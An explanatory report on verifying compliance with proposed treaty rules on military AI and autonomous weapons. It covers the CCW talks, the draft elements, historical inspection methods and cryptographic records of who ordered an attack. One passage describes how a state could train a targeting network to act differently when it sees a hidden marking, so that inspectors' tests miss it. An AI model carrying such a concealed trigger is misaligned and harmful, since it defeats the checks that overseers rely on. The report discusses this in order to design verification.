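# Verification and compliance in arms control treaties on military AI

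## The proposed rules on military AI and what it means to verify them

Military AI is software that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, intelligence or command, and that learns from data or reasons. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The two categories overlap, but many systems fall into only one.

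Military AI and autonomous weapons are overlapping but distinct categories. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can find an incoming missile, track it and fire at it without a sailor approving the shot. The Israeli Harpy, a small drone with a warhead, circles over an area until it detects the signal of an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. Both are autonomous weapons, and both predate any serious use of machine learning in targeting. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, uses machine-learning models to find candidate targets in satellite and drone imagery, and an officer decides whether to strike. It is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon as long as the officer really does decide.

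Most of the diplomacy so far concerns the autonomous weapons. The complaint in ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is that whoever launches one will probably not know who or what it is going to hit, or when, or where. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as a guardian of the laws of war.)

### What a treaty could forbid

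"Regulating autonomous weapons" can mean several quite different things, and some of them are far easier to check than others.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession, so a single undeclared shell is enough to prove a breach. A ban on use lets states keep a weapon but forbids certain uses of it, so evidence of a breach appears only once fighting has begun. ICRC (2026) proposes rules that are partly bans on use. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that people design or use to target humans directly, and restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Those weapons could target a tank but not a bridge, which becomes a military objective only when an army uses it.

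Limits on numbers are the classic tool of nuclear arms control. The New START treaty, for example, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. A limit on development, such as the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, applies before a weapon exists. For military AI, it would cover design work, software training and trials. A duty of human control is more unusual than either limit because it concerns how people and a machine share a decision. An officer who studies a proposed target for ten minutes and one who taps "approve" every four seconds may be using identical equipment.

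Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly want to prohibit some systems outright and restrict the design and use of the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, and a group of delegations backed it in a 2025 working paper for the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which hosts the talks. The draft does not limit the number of weapons.

### Monitoring, verification, compliance

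Monitoring means collecting information about another state's activities. Verification means using that information, along with procedures the parties have agreed on, to judge whether the state is meeting its treaty obligations. Compliance is behaviour that matches what the treaty requires, whatever the motive, so a state with no interest in autonomous weapons can comply with a ban on them without changing its behaviour.

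Suppose a treaty bans drones that choose their own targets, and a state's satellite photographs forty drones on an airfield. Taking the photograph is monitoring. The satellite counts as national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence) because the state owns it and needs no one's permission to use it. Verification is establishing whether the drones choose their own targets and therefore violate the treaty, which the photograph alone cannot show.

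Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, borrows a definition of verification from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that includes both collecting information and judging whether a party is complying. Mittelsteadt also warns that computer scientists use "verification" to mean checking whether a program behaves as expected. An army could verify in this second sense that its targeting software works flawlessly and still breach a treaty that bans that kind of software.

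No inspection scheme catches every violation, so somebody has to decide how much verification is enough. The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense who spent years negotiating nuclear limits with the Soviet Union. Under this standard, verification is effective if a country can detect that the other side has broken the limits "in any militarily significant way" soon enough to respond and so deny it the benefit of cheating.

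Nitze put this in words, but it goes easily into symbols. Let D be the time from the start of the violation to its detection, R the time the other side needs to respond effectively, and A the time the violator needs to turn the violation into a real military advantage. Verification is effective when

D + R < A.

A can't be shorter than the breakout time, the time a state needs to go from compliance to a usable prohibited capability. A may be much longer, because one usable weapon rarely changes the course of a war. For the same reason, a treaty can meet the standard even if some small violations go undetected.

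The same inspectors can be adequate for one rule and useless for another. Suppose they visit once a year and reliably detect any breach, and the other side needs six months to respond. D + R is then at most eighteen months. That leaves plenty of time if cheating means building a class of warships over five years. If cheating means loading new software onto drones that the state already owns, A might be only weeks, and annual visits fail the standard by a wide margin. Verifiability, meaning how reliably and how soon somebody could detect a breach, therefore has to be judged for each rule rather than for military AI as a whole.

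Mittelsteadt also allows for a more modest goal. A mechanism that fails Nitze's standard can still do some good if states can't be confident of cheating undetected. This goal matters because, as Mittelsteadt sensibly assumes, a state with enough will and money could find a way to fool inspectors.

### Where the talks stand

The CCW has 128 parties and works through separate protocols, roughly one for each type of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. In 2023 they instructed a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without prejudging whether the instrument would be legally binding.

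The group met for thirty days over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records an account of that work by the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. From 2024 the delegations worked on a draft known as the rolling text because the chair revised it after each round. The group adopted a report containing the final draft by consensus at the start of September 2026. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

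The Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 into the early hours of 21 November. The parties endorsed the elements but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The fullest account of the adopted final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, is a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under the decision, the GGE has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument setting out how international humanitarian law (IHL, the law of armed conflict) applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The group is then to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Its legal force is therefore still undecided, and the parties will again need consensus to settle it.

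The proposals on the table had been a long way apart.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
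| Adopted decision | An instrument, legal nature open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the adopted wording came about. Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva group that favours a treaty, so the tone is not neutral. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room could quite explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text on the screen still included a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

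Switzerland, which presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward", Jurist reports, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The Swiss view has some merit, because the group must now write the actual text rather than collect elements for it. But that is a small step for three years' work, and the states that opposed binding rules in November will still have a veto in 2028.

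Proposals pass more easily in forums where a majority is enough. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Such votes create no obligations, though, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The nearest precedent is probably the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 of the convention's 128 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞.

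The experts next meet on 1 March 2027. Their instructions include considering measures to help states implement the law. If the instrument is to include any form of reporting or inspection, it would most obviously belong among these measures.

### What the draft provides

The elements that the conference endorsed are the closest thing to a draft treaty. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, sets them out in five parts as provisional consensus. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version, dated 5 June 2026, and delegations changed the wording again in the last days before the September report.

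The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put an understanding on record on 4 September, shortly before the report's adoption, that this depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. The September wording excludes weapons when the people carrying out the attack have themselves chosen a specific target or group of targets, such as one particular formation. A weapon is still covered if they only name a category and the machine selects targets within it. For anyone who hopes to verify compliance some day, a test of capability is at least better than a test of intentions.

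The prohibitions are less helpful. The December text forbids using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise could not be used in compliance with IHL. It also forbids using any autonomous weapon where its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. States are to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply. All of this was more or less illegal already, and the ICRC objects that the September elements do little more than confirm general principles. Because the test is compliance with IHL, the draft's ban on possession depends on a legal judgement about the weapon. An inspector examining a drone would need to know how and where its owner meant to use it.

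The proposed rules call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and list ways to achieve it. Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly on its own, for instance by learning during the mission. There should be a way to deactivate it in good time, though the September version limits this to what is feasible.

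On checking, the draft provides the following.

Legal review comes first. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a state should examine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, and it should do so again after any modification that significantly affects how the weapon finds and engages targets. In December the provision used "should". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online consultation in January 2026 at which some participants objected that legal reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. They seem to have made progress on legal review. By the evening of 4 September the paragraph on it used "must", judging by a statement that Türkiye read out in the same session. Türkiye read the statement to limit the effect of that wording. It understands each "must" as only restating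 duties that a state already has, and it is not a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires such reviews. Either way, a state's own lawyers review its weapon, and no provision obliges the state to show anyone the result.

Under the draft, states should test and evaluate the weapon, including in realistic simulations of operational conditions, so that they understand what it can do and where it fails. The draft sets no passing standard and gives outsiders no role. According to the chair's summary, the September elements do require that the use and expected effects of these weapons can be understood.

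The December text contains almost nothing on records, and no duty to log what a system detected, what it engaged, or who authorised it. Participants in the January consultation noticed that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists all of those, plus explainability, among the September report's omissions. The lack of a logging duty is a serious gap even for a treaty without inspectors, since an army that keeps no logs can't reliably investigate itself. Human Rights Watch also found that the references to design and development were gone, and with them most of the draft's limits on development.

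The only transparency provision is a sentence encouraging states to exchange their practices on legal review voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrecy. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require the sharing of source code or training data. This reading does not bind other governments, but some probably share it. Another clause lets states keep the "minimum quantity necessary" of some prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair took this clause from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. That convention also requires states to report what they keep, but the proposed rules do not, as one participant pointed out in January.

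Each state is responsible for its own compliance. It must take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people under its jurisdiction, and must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken IHL.

The December text does not provide for international verification. It includes no inspections, no mandatory declarations, no international body, and no procedure for one state to demand an explanation from another. The chair's summary of the September elements lists the definition, the applicable law, human control, risk mitigation, and responsibility, but does not mention verification.

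The voluntary instruments outside the CCW do not fill this gap, because they give one state no means of checking on another. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Their commitments include conducting legal reviews, testing their systems, and making the design of military AI auditable, though only by their own defence personnel. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also began in February 2023, in The Hague. About sixty states endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and the United States and China were not among them.

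Specialists would disagree about whether that is a reasonable way to design an agreement or a treaty in name only. The answer depends on how governments behave when nobody can check their compliance, much of which can be tested against evidence. Does weak verifiability keep states out of a treaty, or do they stay out for other reasons and cite verification because it sounds better? Does commercially available AI let states build up their own military industries, so that an agreement among today's leading powers would leave out many of the countries that could field these weapons? And does weak verification lead governments to sign without intending to change what they do?

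## Why limits on military AI are hard to observe

An outsider can see very little of what a weapon's software does. Suppose two armed drones of the same model each have a camera, a radio, an explosive charge and a processor that can recognise vehicles on video. The first drone's software marks a possible target on an operator's screen and waits for the order to attack, while the second's can pick out a vehicle and fly the drone into it without an order. A ban on autonomous weapons would cover only the second drone, even though both have the same hardware.

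An analyst can use satellite photographs to identify a drone's model and count the drones, but not to tell whether they run AI software that a treaty prohibits. Sharper photographs wouldn't help, because a drone looks the same from any distance with or without that software.

An inspector on the airfield can take the casing off. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) suggests that a drone is very likely to be autonomous if it seems to have no way of receiving commands, and very unlikely to be if it has no specialised AI chip. The chip test is probably less reliable than Kallenborn thinks, since the Harpy could find and attack radars on its own long before such chips existed. Neither test can distinguish these two drones, because they have the same radio and the same chip. Finding the chip is only weak evidence of autonomy, since a remotely controlled drone can use it to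 keep tracking a target that its operator has chosen.

An inspector with the source code could learn much more. A competent engineer could trace the program from recognising a vehicle to ordering an attack, and see whether an operator has to give a command in between. Kallenborn notes that autonomy might be just a setting on a drone that otherwise flies by remote control. The engineer would find that setting, and under the GGE chair's understanding, which is based on what a weapon can do, the rules would cover the drone even with the setting off. But the engineer would also need to confirm that the drone is running this code. Few armies would agree to any of this, because the same code shows how the drone finds targets and copes with jamming.

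If a drone reacts faster than a person could, or if hundreds of drones adapt to events together, an observer can infer that a human operator probably wasn't choosing each target. A single drone attacking a single truck gives no such clue. The wreckage may hold flight logs and video, unless the drone encrypted its data or destroyed itself. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn reports that the head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. Even proof that a drone can attack by itself would not show that it did so in that attack.

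Even the best of these inspections goes out of date quickly. Suppose inspectors read the code on Monday and correctly confirm that every drone on the base waits for its operator. On Tuesday a technician could install the autonomous version on all of them, then remove it before the next visit.

### How inspectors told two missiles apart

Inspectors have dealt with weapons that look alike before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which had three nuclear warheads, but not the SS-25, which had one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The same plant at Votkinsk made both missiles, and both travelled on trucks. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the Americans worried that the Soviets would hide a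 banned SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* records that inspectors at the former launcher factory could simply count axles, because an SS-20 launcher had six. Counting axles could not show what was inside a sealed canister, so the two governments agreed to measure the neutrons that nuclear warheads give off.

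The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how this worked. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and measured the neutrons coming from each type of missile. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. On later inspections of SS-20 bases that the Soviets had converted for other missiles, the Americans set up their detectors outside each canister, and both sides recorded the results. If a reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the inspectors accepted the missile as permitted. If it wasn't, the Soviets had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

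The method worked because inspectors had only a narrow question to answer about a physical object. The 50 percent margin could be that wide presumably because one warhead and three give very different readings. The inspectors also learned little else about the missile, since they usually measured only the outside of the canister. The Soviets couldn't have turned an SS-25 into an SS-20 overnight by loading new software. Neutron detectors stayed in use for decades. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes a newer model that American inspectors took to Russia to confirm that objects were not nuclear.

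### Why a neural network gives no such reading

No known measurement does for military AI what the neutron count did for missiles. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, write that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against an objective standard. They say AI has no equivalent that would reveal a harmful behaviour before it happens.

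The difficulty comes from how these systems store what they have learned. The part of the drone's software that recognises vehicles is a neural network, which consists of many numbers adjusted during training until the network gives good answers. An inspector could copy all of those numbers and still not know what the network would do with a school bus in fog. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability are trying to translate such numbers into concepts that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept. Their position paper doesn't test those methods, but it sets the right standard for a treaty, because an accused government will have its own experts to dispute the evidence.

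Testing a network can reveal honest mistakes, but it is much less useful against a state that cheats. If inspectors show the network n scenes, chosen at random from the conditions it would meet in war, and it never picks a forbidden target, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean tests, that limit is one in a thousand. But a state could train the network to behave differently when it sees a particular painted marking, and not tell the inspectors about the marking. The inspectors couldn't test every possible image either, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has so many possible versions that the total is a number with more than 24,000 digits.

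Inspectors can't get proof of what a neural network will recognise, but this matters more for some rules than for others. A ban on attacking without an operator's command mostly concerns the ordinary code around the network, which an engineer can read. The ICRC's proposal to let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature depends on what the network recognises, so inspectors would need that proof to check compliance.

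### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

INF inspectors needed to see very little of a missile, but inspectors of military AI would need to see almost everything. More access makes cheating easier to detect but may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. This transparency-security trade-off is much harsher for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers the most developed explanation of this difference, based on two variables, distinguishability and integration.

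Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. It has four attributes. The first is physical properties. A battleship has armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a microbe looks the same in a weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory. The second is the development pathway, the route from research to production, which may be the same for both uses or split early. The third is doctrine and deployment, which cover where and how people use the technology. The Soviet Union, for example, came to keep its military missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets stood on well-known launch pads. The fourth is conversion speed, which is how fast an owner could turn the civilian version into a weapon. Slow conversion gives other states time to notice. When distinguishability is low, a state needs more information to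 catch a violation.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Its two attributes are pervasiveness (the range and depth of those uses) and marginal cost (the cost of developing and deploying each additional unit). Cheap technologies spread further, especially if they began as commercial products. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected state. An inspector looking for armed drones at a factory may learn the weak points of unarmed drones that use the same parts. The factory may also be near other secret equipment. The inspectors' government could use what they learn about production to choose targets for bombing or sabotage, or pass trade secrets to its own companies.

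Combining the variables gives four predictions.

| Technology | Main problem | Predicted result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, little integrated | Few problems of either kind | Best prospects for a treaty | 2 |
| Hard to distinguish, little integrated | Detecting violations | Modest prospects; intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 6 |
| Easy to distinguish, highly integrated | Protecting secrets | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections | 16 |
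| Hard to distinguish, highly integrated | Both | A "dead zone" where treaties fail | 5 |

### What their data show

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every type of weapon or weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution. The list has 24 technologies, some of which changed character over time, so the dataset has 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored the two variables as high or low and examined any attempts at a treaty.

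Vaynman and Volpe's most persuasive evidence comes from long-range missiles, because the technology changed while the two governments stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time the Soviets launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so the Americans asked to inspect military and civilian facilities. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger and visibly different. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. But the Soviets had also caught up in numbers, and American spy satellites had improved. On the satellites, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets.

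Nuclear technology posed a hard detection problem that inspections could solve. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors had to go inside to check. Most governments accepted them, and one explanation is that inspecting a civilian reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they didn't raise any wider military risk.

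The five cases in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953 and space technology from 1970. Only biotechnology has its own treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because verification problems left it badly flawed. That seems too generous, since the theory predicts no agreement. If failed negotiations and treaties with weak verification both support the theory, it's hard to say what evidence would count against it. The convention is also the most important case for the draft on autonomous weapons, which could likewise become a treaty with no inspection system.

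Among the other cases, cyber weapons are a strong one. Companies test their own defences with the same programs that attackers use, and the United States opposed the cyberspace disarmament treaties that Russia repeatedly proposed at the United Nations. Motor vehicles are a weaker case, because the lack of a treaty probably has less to do with inspections than with how few governments would want to limit lorries.

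Vaynman and Volpe date drones' move into the dead zone to 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial licence for one. Before then, they explain, almost all drones were military and easy to recognise. Since 1987, the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their export rules, had covered drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The rules remained in force after cheap civilian drones arrived, but by 2012 they covered only 7 percent of drone systems. States considered stronger limits but agreed on none. This is fairly good evidence that controls became less effective as the technology spread, though the 2006 date is based on a single event in one country, and another scholar might have chosen a different one.

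The dataset has only five cases, and one treaty in five attempts is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 1 percent to about 70 percent. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because it treats the cases as independent. The scoring also relies on judgement. A published codebook applies the same questions to every technology, but when the attributes point in different directions, the coder has to decide which matters most. The dataset is good evidence that the two variables affect what kind of verification states will accept, but it can't support a precise forecast for AI.

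### The anti-satellite talks

The main test case for the dead zone is a series of failed US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons, which destroy or disable satellites.

Space was once easy to monitor. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no verification provisions, because American officials believed US intelligence could tell an ordinary Soviet satellite from an orbiting bomb. Monitoring became harder during the 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Conventional forces and businesses such as shipping had also come to rely on satellites, so inspections would have revealed more military and commercial information.

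Formal talks began in 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which hadn't yet flown. Gleason (2024) says they did so because it had a robotic arm, could manoeuvre, and could bring objects back from orbit in its cargo bay. The Americans regarded it as a civilian vehicle and refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. The talks made little progress before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended them in December 1979. Yet in June of that year the two governments had signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, which they could easily distinguish.

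The Soviets made new proposals in the early 1980s, and the Reagan administration rejected them. It told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some spacecraft with other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help in principle, but what they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". Reagan's officials also argued, in a statement the CIA has released, that the United States and its allies depended on so few satellites that even small-scale cheating could do disproportionate harm. By Nitze's standard, the time between a violation and a real military advantage would have been very short. Talks in the late 1980s also failed.

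This fits the theory almost perfectly, but in Gleason's account the Carter-era negotiators were still discussing useful limits when the talks ended. They had considered restricting only weapons recognisably built to attack satellites, and prohibiting countries from touching another country's satellite or changing its orbit. Reagan's priority was missile defence, including interceptors in space. Nobody could reliably tell such an interceptor from an anti-satellite weapon, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons might have restricted interceptors too. Gleason considers this the key reason for the Reagan administration's refusal, and says the administration preferred to cite verification in public.

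Other documents support parts of both accounts. Reagan's letter to Congress, in the Reagan Library (1984), cites "significant difficulties of verification", but also the threat from Soviet satellites that could find targets for Soviet forces. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, had wanted to continue the American weapon programme, and Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, quotes his view that "we must test against targets in space". But the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows Carter's officials acknowledging the verification problem and ordering a study of ways to reduce it. They did so in private, so the problem can't have been only an excuse.

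The two explanations also overlap. Even if Gleason is right about missile defence, the problem was still that two kinds of weapon were too similar and the United States wanted one of them. A government that plans to buy thousands of remotely controlled drones has the same reason to be wary of a ban on autonomous ones.

### Where military AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They think military AI will be hard to tell from civilian AI without access to its inner workings, and that armed forces and companies will use AI too widely to allow that access. But military AI includes very different systems, and not all of them belong in this dead zone. Only the Phalanx and the drones in this table have a close match in the dataset. The other placements are judgements based on the same criteria.

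| System | Easy to tell from civilian technology? | Integration | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radar weapon such as the Harpy | Yes | Low | Best prospects |
| Naval air-defence gun such as the Phalanx | Yes | High | Modest, with limited inspections |
| Large armed drone | Usually | High in armed forces | Modest, with limited inspections |
| Software for nuclear command | No | Low, but probably rising | Modest, with intrusive inspections |
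| Small attack drone | No | High | Dead zone |
| Targeting software such as Maven | No | High | Dead zone |

These predictions are too optimistic for a rule about autonomy. They are based on whether an outsider can tell a military technology from a civilian one, but the two drones on the airfield are both plainly military, and the treaty would ban only one of them. A limit on how many large armed drones a state owns might work well because they are easy to recognise and count, but a rule that each of them must wait for an operator would run into every problem described above.

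The prediction for nuclear command software is doubtful for another reason. Integration measures how much inspectors might learn about other systems, but it is a poor measure of how secret the inspected system is. No nuclear power is likely to show foreigners the software that transmits its launch orders, even if that software is isolated from other systems. The software may not stay isolated, since Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to link its forces through a shared, AI-assisted command network includes nuclear command and control.

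The evidence is thinnest for targeting software. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, such as guidance packages and intelligence sensors, and Maven would almost certainly have been among them. Including such technologies would have made the theory look stronger, because semiconductors, satellite navigation and high-performance computers are all hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no arms control treaty limits them. But governments had little reason to want those limits, so the exclusion makes the test fairer. It also leaves the dataset without a case like Maven. Small autonomous drones at least resemble a technology in the data, while the forecast for targeting software rests on the theory alone.

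## Methods for checking compliance

Nobody can reliably confirm in advance that a drone will wait for its operator's order, but an army could prove afterwards that the operator gave one. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to do this. It is a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) updates the proposal. Other researchers propose limiting externally visible features, letting inspectors examine part of the weapon, or monitoring the computers that train the software.

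### Records that show who ordered an attack

Under this scheme, remotely controlled weapons stay legal, but an accountable person must control every attack they make. Altmann counts around 40 countries that already own armed drones, and armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. Gubrud and Altmann propose that they keep the video and data that the operator saw, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands that the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be stored in physical keys that the two people carry, and the weapon wouldn't work without the keys. The record starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to fire.

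The army keeps all of this and hands over only a hash, a short string that a standard mathematical function computes from the recording. In Mittelsteadt's example, one common function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. Handing over the hash therefore commits the army to one version of the recording without revealing it.

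A device on the operator's console computes the hash and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a glass box because its hardware and software are public. A second glass box, on the weapon, stores the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash to the weapon, whose glass box stores it. If the order came before the shot and the weapon's glass box contains the console's hash, then the console and the weapon were in contact and the order could have caused the shot.

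A treaty organisation would keep a register of remotely operated weapons, visit bases to check that the glass boxes work, and download the codes. Anyone who stole its database would learn only the times of attacks, most of which the enemy already knows.

Suppose a drone from Country A destroys a lorry in Country B at 18:42 on 3 March. B's forces were jamming radio signals in the valley that evening, so B suspects that the drone chose the lorry on its own. In April, inspectors make a routine visit to A's base and download the codes for March. In May, B files a complaint, with its jamming logs and some fragments of the missile as evidence.

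The organisation has to decide whether the weapon was A's and whether the evidence justifies an inquiry. Kallenborn notes that groups such as Conflict Armament Research already trace drones through their components, so there is a precedent for identifying the weapon. Staff then search the database for shots at about 18:42. The codes include times but not locations, so several shots may match, and A has to say which one belongs to this attack. For that shot, the console's box recorded an order at 18:42:07 and the drone's box recorded a launch at 18:42:09. The drone's box also contains the console's code, so the jamming hadn't cut the link completely.

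In October the organisation asks for the recording. Altmann would allow a delay of some months, probably not much more than a year, so that the footage no longer helps an enemy. A hands it over, and staff compute the hash again. It matches the one that inspectors downloaded in April, so nobody has altered the recording since then. The video shows the valley, the lorry, and an operator who watches the lorry for fifty seconds before selecting it and firing. The organisation finds that a person ordered the attack, which does not settle whether the lorry was a lawful target.

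If the hashes hadn't matched, the organisation would have found that A had handed over an altered recording. If A's drone had plainly fired but no code existed, A would have broken at least its duty to keep records, and quite possibly its duty of human control. If A had refused to hand over the recording, the organisation couldn't have established who chose the lorry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, suggests that a treaty could define such a refusal as a violation in itself.

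The recordings would be especially useful for judging how much control the operator had. Investigators could time each decision and see, for example, whether an officer was approving a target every four seconds. But the treaty would have to define how much time and information is enough. Gubrud and Altmann set a demanding standard, under which the commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An army that finds its targets with software like Maven would probably not meet this standard.

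A matching hash shows that a recording hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate when the army made it. Its accuracy depends on the glass boxes, which would remain for years on equipment that the inspected army owns. Altmann says that researchers still need to test the boxes, study cheating systematically, and work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack.

The gap on self-destroying weapons is serious. A drone that fires missiles returns with its glass box, but a small attack drone explodes, so it would have to send its data to the control station beforehand, and the station would store both hashes. Inspectors would then lose the separate record on the weapon, which made the evidence hard to fake. Most other methods also work badly for small attack drones.

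The records also do not show what a weapon can do. A drone with an autonomous mode that is never used can produce years of recordings with no violations. The method can therefore check compliance with a duty to control each attack, but not with a ban on owning weapons that could attack by themselves. This matters for the CCW draft, which defines autonomous weapons by what they can do.

A finding that comes months after the attack would also fail Nitze's standard if a violator could gain a real advantage within weeks. It could still discourage routine cheating, especially if the organisation selects some attacks at random, as Altmann suggests. If a fraction p of an army's records are false, the chance that a random sample of k records includes at least one of them is

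1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for a similar scheme in data centres. If 1 percent of the records are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one false record with 95 percent probability, and this probability is nearly the same whether the army made ten thousand attacks or a million. Staff would still have to recognise the record as false, and no sample can include an attack that the army never recorded.

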